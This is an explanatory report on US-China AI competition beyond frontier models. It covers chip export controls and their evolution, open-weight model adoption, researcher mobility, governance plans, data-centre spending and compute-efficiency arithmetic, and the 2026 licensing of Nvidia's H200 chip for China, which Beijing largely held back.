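# US-China competition in AI beyond frontier models: chips, model adoption, researchers and rules

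## The four contests and the terms needed to follow them

The United States and China are the two largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military strength. Discussion of their rivalry usually focuses on which country has the most capable model, but they also compete over the supply of computing power, whose models the rest of the world uses, where AI researchers work, and the international rules for the technology. Private companies, universities and other governments make many of the decisions in all four contests.

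Two AI models on sale in January 2026 had the same test score but differed in price and in how much control buyers had over the software. GPT-5.2, from the American company OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, both scored 47 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and Kimi cost $1.20. Anyone could also download Kimi and run it on their own machines, while only OpenAI and its partners could do that with GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since replaced both, but price and control still matter to buyers.

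The two countries may have different goals. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China technology analyst Kyle Chan argued that American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. Chinese policy aims more at putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Chan's fellow guest, the former White House official R. David Edelman, agreed that "race" is too simple a word. Neither concluded that capability is unimportant, and Chan wants the United States to keep its lead in cyber capabilities in particular, because if China developed them first, it could test them on American defences.

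### How developers train and serve a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer splits text into tokens, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which the developer trains further to follow instructions or to reason in steps. Training runs on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips.

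The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. By Luong's figures, the largest American run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than thirty times as many as the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The gap between the two countries' models on tests is far smaller.

Inference means running the finished model for users. Each token of an answer requires another pass through the weights, so the computation needed grows with use, and grows quickly when models work as agents on long tasks. Developers can reduce it by designing models that use only some of their weights at a time. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion of them for each token. Chan doubts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will ever match Nvidia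 chip for chip, but thinks Chinese chips may be good enough for inference. If so, a shortage of the best chips hurts Chinese developers more in training models than in running them for users.

Compute, in what follows, means the chips, data centres and electricity that both activities need.

A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or an approved provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, but may keep the training data and code private. Weights alone don't show how a model was made, so Edelman's comparison of a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe suits fully open-source models better. The difference matters for policy because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, whereas a closed model's owner can quickly cut off a customer or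 a whole country. The owner cannot so easily stop distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Who makes an AI chip

Most advanced AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Their production passes through several companies in several countries:

- **Design.** Nvidia, in California, leads. It draws up the chip and writes much of the software that developers use to program it, but owns no chip factory.
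- **Fabrication.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips, for Nvidia and for most of Nvidia's rivals.
- **Chipmaking machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix of South Korea has led this market, ahead of Samsung and the American company Micron.

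Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain where so few suppliers operate that they can cut others off. China is responding with substitution, which means replacing a scarce input with another. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC fabricates chips in China. Chan described an attempt to reproduce nearly the whole industry within China, from lithography to chemicals and design software, which no single country has done before. In the meantime, Chinese engineers link larger numbers of weaker chips together and make finer patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Chan doubts that they will catch up fully, since TSMC and Nvidia are also advancing.

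### What each government can control

| Contest | What the two sides contest | Levers in Washington | Levers in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | Access to advanced chips, to the machines that make them and to data centres | Licences for American chips and for many foreign goods that depend on American technology | Purchases by Chinese companies, subsidies for local chips and power, exports of raw materials |
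| Model diffusion | Whose models developers, companies, scientists and the public use | Government purchasing, export promotion, limits on foreign access to closed models | Subsidies for users, adoption targets, pressure on what Chinese laboratories release |
| Researcher mobility | Where trained people study, work and found companies | Visas, research funding, limits on Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers | Posts and funding at home, limits on travel |
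| Governance norms | Which principles, technical standards and institutions other countries accept | Domestic law, diplomacy, conditions on exports | Domestic law, diplomacy, new institutions |

Governments have the most control over compute, because chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. Washington still needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Beijing can influence demand. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that TikTok's owner was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly to guard against geopolitical trouble and partly to heed Beijing's call.

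Model diffusion is harder to steer because users in third countries (those other than the United States and China) largely decide which models to use, and many of them distrust both suppliers. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry that Washington might one day shut off the American services their companies depend on, and that Chinese technology might carry hidden risks. Some companies told Edelman privately that they were uneasy about Chinese open models but would use them anyway, at around 5% of the American price.

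Edelman named talent as the main reason to bet on the United States for new inventions, since the technical staff of its leading laboratories come from all over the world. A government can refuse such people entry or make them want to leave much more easily than it can bring them together. Neither the United States nor China can bind other countries to its norms. Each has to persuade or pay other governments, or build institutions they want to join, as China did in July 2026 when it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

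### From the 2022 chip controls to the 2025 national plans

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rules, set out in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for Chinese plants that made certain advanced chips. These were logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better with three-dimensional transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while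 BIS would judge applications for multinationals' plants in China case by case.

The same package required Americans to get a licence before supporting chip development or production at such plants. This requirement took effect on October 12, nine days before the limits on the chips themselves. BIS justified all of these rules on military and human-rights grounds (weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance) rather than as a way to secure commercial leadership in AI.

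The 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing the links and leaving the processor fast. Nvidia sold such chips to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a criterion. Under its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area. BIS also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, so that they could not avoid the restrictions by buying through foreign subsidiaries.

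Chinese developers could still get around the controls by renting chips. BIS asked for public comment in 2023 on companies that rent out computing power, and Chinese developers went on to lease Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department did not tighten its limits on that remote access until November 2026, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews. Earlier, in January 2026, Washington had loosened the controls by opening a licensing route to China for one Nvidia chip, the H200.

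Two events in January 2025 changed the argument. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions on chip exports to nearly the whole world. Despite its name, the rule concerned chips and not model diffusion, the spread of models into use. Allies objected, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May. The other event was the release of R1 by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. R1 is an open-weight reasoning model that came close to the best American systems despite the chip controls. Luong credits it with popularising two techniques in open models that are now standard: activating only part of a large model at a time, and reasoning through intermediate steps before answering.

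Six months later both governments published plans, three days apart. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, the White House stated that the country is in a race for global dominance and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This ties the spread of American products to the making of rules. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised the means as full-stack export, in which American companies sell chips, models, software and services abroad as one package to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls and for action against Chinese influence in international bodies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, read the plan as a shift from restricting chips towards promoting American technology overseas.

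The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, dated July 26, 2025, calls AI an international public good. It favours the United Nations as the main channel for rules, cross-border open-source communities, common standards for computing power, and help for poorer countries in building their own AI. It names no rival and sets no budget or deadline. Its appeal to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is easy to read as an objection to export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found that the American plan treats partners more antagonistically than the Chinese plan does, mostly as customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

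In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, followed with a domestic counterpart, the "AI Plus" policy. It set targets for the use of AI in science, industry, public services and government, and made adoption the central aim of Chinese AI policy. The two governments differ in emphasis, as the White House had also identified slow adoption in large organisations as the bottleneck and had argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

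### The difference in scale

Spending on data centres is the simplest measure of the compute gap between the two countries, though the size of the gap depends on which companies are counted. For 2025, Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of at least $350 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. The Chinese figure covers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, but leaves out the state telecoms companies and ByteDance, one of the country's biggest spenders. Bank of America had estimated up to $98 billion for China as a whole. The American lead was therefore more than eight to one using the Bloomberg figure for China, and between three and four to one using Bank of America's.

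Both sides have spent far more in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the October guidance of the same four American companies and got $720–740 billion for the year, including some spending on things other than data centres. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, projected 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for China and about $800 billion for the United States. Rhodium counts telecoms companies and ByteDance, so its Chinese figure is not comparable with the $40 billion series. It also projected Chinese growth of 103% for the year, which implies spending of near $68 billion in 2025. On these figures, the four American companies' spending is roughly five times China's in both years, even though China's doubled.

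The two countries are closer in data centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates it at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so they are a poor guide to the quality of the chips that use it.

Export controls explain part of the spending gap. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, according to Rhodium. Finance also limits Chinese companies' spending. The combined free cash flow (the cash left over after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies are under the same strain. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). American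 companies have covered the shortfall largely by issuing bonds, which Chinese AI companies have hardly done.

Rhodium expected Chinese spending to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, but made that forecast before Washington tightened the rules on rented chips. Tencent has since considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, ChinaTechNews reported, citing unnamed people.

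## Frameworks for explaining how the contests affect one another

American chip controls are part of the contest over compute, but much of the argument about them is over how they affect whose models the world uses, where researchers go, and who writes the rules. A move in one contest can affect another through substitution, complementarity, feedback or bargaining, and each mechanism requires different evidence.

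Substitution, as when Chinese developers replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, weakens a control over time and can create a competitor, because the substitute's maker gains customers and experience. It is hard to prove that a control caused the substitution, because that requires knowing roughly what the developer would have done otherwise. A company that writes more efficient software after losing access to chips might have written it anyway to save money.

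Two inputs are complements when each is worth little without the other. Chips can't run without electricity, and a free model is of little use to a hospital with nobody to install it. When inputs are complements, a shortage in one contest can lead to a shortage in another. For example, a researcher who cannot get chips at home may take a job abroad. Two inputs can also be both complements and substitutes. Better training methods let a developer reach a given result with fewer chips, but they are also worth more to a developer with more chips.

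Feedback occurs when the effects of a change act back on whatever caused it. For example, free models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers, so a small early lead grows. Feedback can also shrink an advantage, as when export controls push the target country to make its own chips, leaving fewer companies for the controls to hurt. A claim of feedback needs evidence for every link in the chain, and often at least one link is unmeasured.

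Political scientists call bargaining across issues "issue linkage." A government makes a concession in one contest in return for something in another. It might loosen chip rules, for instance, in exchange for steadier supplies of minerals. The two issues need no technical connection, because governments link them rather than markets or engineering. A bargain can take effect in a day and collapse just as quickly, and it usually produces dated announcements.

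### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use commercial networks to coerce others. Networks tend to grow unevenly because newcomers prefer to join where many others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another payment instructions, grew from about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper, faster payments, but they also unintentionally gave governments a way to monitor or block much of the world's banking.

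A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it or shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to monitor others and to exclude them, as long as they agreed. With the internet, Washington could require American companies to hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off, so Farrell and Newman expected it to use the internet for surveillance but not exclusion.

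The theory fits the chip industry well. TSMC and ASML are hubs, BIS has the legal powers, and Washington has needed Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation because the hubs lie outside its territory. The theory also applies to closed models, because their providers can see what customers send and can cut off their access, but it doesn't apply to open weights that someone has already downloaded. Hugging Face, the American platform on which developers share open models, is a hub to some extent, but Alibaba launched an alternative called ModelScope in 2022.

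Farrell and Newman expect such networks to resist change in the short to medium term, because many users would have to switch to a rival hub at once. They were disputing Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's view that dependence tends to run both ways and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. If Chinese developers lost access to American chips and soon trained equally good models on Chinese ones, that would support Keohane and Nye. The timing matters a good deal because the chip controls are already four years old.

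Chinese chokepoints, such as the processing of rare earths, are less of a problem for the theory because Farrell and Newman already counted China among the few powers that increasingly benefit from such positions. Two governments that can each cut the other off have reason to negotiate, and Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. The theory helps identify who can threaten whom, but is less useful for predicting the terms they will agree on.

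### The weakest link

*The Weakest Link*, a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), identifies chips, energy, data and talent as inputs to AI and argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". This is the strictest form of complementarity. If each input had a score, a country's strength would equal its lowest score, and improving any other input would not make the country stronger.

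ARI put the United States ahead in compute and thought China might have the advantage in the other three. American data centres used an estimated 184–231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 in China, but China consumes about twice as much electricity overall and so has more to divert. When ARI wrote, American AI companies faced at least 47 copyright suits over training data, while Chinese companies faced about five. If ARI is right, each government should gain most from addressing its own shortage, which is chips for China and may become power for the United States.

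Some Chinese evidence fits this. Luong noted that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, yet data centres in these regions ran at only 20–30% of capacity. A lack of cheap power was evidently not the cause, but a shortage of nearby customers could explain the low use as well as a shortage of good chips could.

The weakest-link view fails where one input can make up for a shortage of another. If Chinese models keep improving while chips stay scarce, then limited compute hinders China's progress without capping it. ARI's own paper includes another possible example. Some companies say that AI lets them do the same amount of software engineering with fewer people, which would make a shortage of engineers less of a constraint.

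### What a composite score leaves out

National rankings usually add the inputs up. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for instance, combines indicators such as research, investment and infrastructure into a weighted total for each country. Suppose two imaginary countries are scored out of ten on ARI's four inputs. One gets 9 for compute, 3 for energy, 6 for data and 6 for talent, and the other gets 6 for each. Both average 6, but if the weakest input sets the limit, the first country's overall score is 3 and the second's is 6.

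If the unbalanced country's compute score rises from 9 to 10, its average rises by a quarter of a point, even though it has no electricity to run the new chips. Any weighted total assumes that the inputs do not interact, because an extra point of compute adds the same amount whatever the other scores are.

A single capability score can also hide a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Luong used to compare the two countries' models. The paper's scale predicts most benchmark scores well, but some Claude models scored higher than it predicted on a coding test and lower on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

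The scale also omits speed and price, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the contest over adoption. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, for example, had equal scores on another index but very different prices. If a chip shortage led a developer to build cheaper models, the developer could win customers abroad without any change in its capability score.

### Adoption as the source of national advantage

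Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks discussions of technological rivalry overrate invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and concluded that the largest gains went to countries that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States had more mechanical engineers, who carried new manufacturing methods from one industry to the next. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but was slower to adopt computers in other industries, and it never overtook the United States.

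In this account, a broad supply of ordinary engineers matters most, along with the schools and standards that produce them. For AI, the theory predicts that a country with many people able to adapt a model for use in a bank or a steelworks will gain more, over decades, than one with a few outstanding laboratories. It also implies that open models and engineers are complements, so a Chinese open model may raise productivity as much in the United States as in China if American companies have the staff to use it.

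Ding has been sceptical about China on these grounds, because the country does better on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely it uses new technology. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 are consistent with his view, putting AI adoption at 28.3% in the United States and 16.3% in China, though Luong cautions that the data for China were weaker. User counts are also weak evidence of how much more a factory or an office produces.

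Evidence would count against Ding's theory if it showed that a country had adopted a technology widely without becoming more productive, or that a lead in invention had given a country an advantage before adoption had time to matter. The second possibility is more plausible for AI than it was for electricity, since a laboratory can use its models to speed up its own research and may pull far ahead during the years other companies take to reorganise their work.

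### Two loops, one digital and one physical

Luong also stresses adoption but rates China's position more highly, because adoption there produces data as well as output. In what Luong calls the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish models, other developers adapt them, and everyone builds on the results. DeepSeek built one of its smaller reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance built a popular video-captioning model on another Qwen release. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use the models and generate data, which developers use to improve the models for more demanding work.

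Small models connect the two. They are cheap to adapt from an open base model and can run on modest hardware inside a factory. Luong cites a paper by Nvidia researchers, who put the cost of small models at a tenth to a thirtieth of a frontier model's and expect them to do most of the routine work in systems of AI agents.

On this account, American chip controls mainly affect the digital loop, where developers need advanced chips to train large models, and have little effect on the physical one. If so, China's industrial AI should keep improving however strict the controls become. Luong warns that Washington may be "targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

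The evidence for the physical loop is thin. At one factory in Guangdong, AI using data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This shows that AI can save money, but to complete the loop, the factory's data would also have to produce better models, preferably for other factories too. Luong reports several obstacles to this. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, described the country's high-quality data as fragmented and called it a leading bottleneck. Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data between companies. The government has set up a registry for public data and lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, but neither measure guarantees that manufacturers will share their camera data.

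Luong's claim about the controls also requires the loops to be fairly independent, and they may not be. Small models often start as copies of larger ones or learn from a larger model's answers. If chip controls held back China's large models, they would probably hold back its small models later, unless Chinese factories switched to foreign open models. It would be strong evidence for Luong if China's small models kept improving for years while its large ones stagnated. If both slowed down together, that would mean the controls had affected factories too.

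### Several races at once

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies concentrate on scale. Efficiency is the clearest example of substitution. One method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba has used it to halve the memory that some Qwen models need, and Moonshot built it into training so that one of its reasoning models runs with four bits per number. DeepSeek's V3.2 needs less computation to relate the parts of a long text to one another, and it nearly matched GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute.

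Progress in one race helps in the others. A model that needs less memory can run outside a large data centre, possibly on a phone, which makes it easier to give away and to build into products. Chinese companies hope to then charge for integration and support. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a handset with an assistant that operates apps for the user, although such phones have had trouble accessing major apps, including WeChat.

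Chan attributes this approach partly to chip controls and smaller budgets, and partly to Beijing's policies. If these constraints are the main reason, Chinese companies should return to building on a larger scale whenever they can get the chips and money. If policy is the main reason, they should keep their emphasis on adoption and physical products even when chips are plentiful. Rhodium's projection that Chinese data centre spending would double in 2026 fits the first prediction better than it fits Chan's description of "a fundamentally different bet".

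Chan's framework predicts that China can lead in some races while trailing in scale. It would be much less useful if the companies with the most compute were also the most efficient. American laboratories are pursuing efficiency too, so the important question is how far efficiency gains can close a hardware gap when both sides are improving.

### How far efficiency can make up for hardware

Researchers often combine the two in a measure called effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data:

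effective compute = hardware × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a country has 1 unit of hardware, its rival has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so efficiency after *t* years is 6ᵗ. Without any new chips, the country reaches its rival's present level when 6ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6, or 1.29 years (a little over 15 months).

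If the rival uses the same methods, its efficiency has also risen tenfold, and its effective compute is now 100 against the country's 10. Efficiency gains have brought the country to a level the frontier passed earlier, but the ratio is still ten to one. These gains matter if a control is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of someone's hands, because the control can only delay their getting it. They matter less if the aim is to stay ahead.

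The 15-month estimate depends heavily on the sixfold figure, which is uncertain. Ho and colleagues first estimated how much capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a constant recipe. They then attributed the improvement in frontier models that compute didn't explain to better methods. Estimates from the three families differed widely, and the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

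| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Time to reach a level that now takes ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | Never |
| 2 times | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 40 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months |
| 50 times | Top of both ranges | 7 months |

The country would do better if its hardware grew too. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability, and hardware and methods together raise the frontier by about 0.55 points a year. If two countries shared all their methods and expanded their hardware at the same rate, the one with ten times the compute would therefore stay only about eight months ahead.

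Actual training runs do not fit the formula neatly. The thirtyfold difference between the largest American and Chinese runs of 2025 should produce a gap of nearly 0.6 points, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, yet Luong found American closed models only slightly ahead on most measures. Perhaps xAI used its compute less well than Alibaba, or Chinese developers learned from American models' outputs. Extra compute may also improve models less than the Llama results suggest.

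The same method may be worth more to the side with more computing power. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the principle with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Where this holds, a shared method widens the gap in effective compute. But the transformer experiments were tiny by modern standards, so it is very uncertain whether their results hold at the scale of real training runs.

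Distillation has the opposite effect, because the leader has already done much of the computation behind what the follower learns. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a country using distillation could catch up faster than the table implies, at least to levels its rival has already reached.

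Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier, and less than seven times the largest Chinese training run of 2025.

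Much of the gain came after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

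Not every developer has these methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. If it does, a laboratory that keeps its methods secret has an advantage beyond its hardware, and the people who know those methods become more valuable to its rivals.

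Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so a chip shortage can also slow efficiency gains. Even if a Chinese developer can assemble enough chips for one large training run, it may test far fewer ideas beforehand than an American competitor.

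## Nvidia's H200 chip, approved by Washington and held back by Beijing

In 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, for sale to China, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the company has since brought out two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Chinese chips still lack some of the H200's capabilities, and Chinese developers want it for training. Farrell and Newman's theory explains why a government would threaten to cut off such a supply, but it is less useful for explaining why the buyer's government would turn it down.

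### How Washington came to allow the sales

The Trump administration had already halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In October, Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea for talks that also covered rare earths. Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

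Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. BIS could still refuse, but it expected about 100 more applications a year because exporters now had a reason to apply.

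BIS also changed its justification. In 2022 it defended its controls on military and human-rights grounds. In 2026 it wrote of preserving American technological superiority, and it designed the conditions partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Selling China a lot of compute is consistent with that aim, as long as Americans have more.

Trump called the 25% payment a tariff, and Nvidia had to pay it when bringing the chips into the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips going to China from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore had to import the chips before sending them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why Washington charged the tariff on import.

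### What the rule requires

An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to satisfy a list of conditions.

| Condition | What the exporter must show | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Total processing performance is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | The American lead in newer chips |
| US supply | Exports will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips | American buyers' place in the queue |
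| Foundry capacity | Production for China will not displace similar or better chips for American users | Access to factories such as TSMC's |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau come to no more than half of shipments to US customers | The American lead in quantity |
| End users | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, or for blacklisted parties | US forces and their allies |
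| Remote access | The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter lists any from China, Russia and six other places | The end-user rule, which a banned user could otherwise evade by renting |
| Physical security | The buyer has measures to guard the chips | Against theft and resale |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory checks samples from each shipment in the United States | Against chips that are better than the licence describes |

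Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not qualify by designing a new chip just under the limits.

BIS measures volume in processing performance, which for a single model is the same as counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the launch, it could export 500,000 to China and Macau. BIS applies the cap to each model separately, so American purchases of newer chips don't raise the H200 limit. China's share of total compute would therefore be well under half the American share even if Nvidia used its whole allowance.

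The conditions on supply and foundry capacity are harder to check. Whether an H200 for China displaces a chip for an American customer depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made, which outsiders can't observe. BIS promised to routinely confirm exporters' certifications, but the exporters supply the data.

One provision affects the competition over open models. If a buyer rents out its computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Because publishing weights transfers them to everybody, the provision, read literally, would stop a Chinese developer that rented licensed H200s from releasing the resulting model openly. This could matter a lot if BIS enforced it, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run cloud businesses and had approval to buy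 the chips.

The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, a limit relevant to the overseas data centres they rent.

### Beijing's limits on imports

By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten had the same limit, they could buy up to a million chips in total.

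On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington may have caused part of the delay in the first half of the year, because its approvals took months.

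After that, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to import limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. The Information reported these details, which Reuters relayed in a story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

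The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Most of the chips covered by US licences had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. AsiaOne reported that by early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

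Reuters attributed the limits to Beijing's reluctance to rely on American technology, which is plausible and fits the preference for Chinese chips in inference. But the two Chinese agencies Reuters asked did not respond, and Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips or for concessions on other issues.

### Nvidia's halt and Huang's return

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

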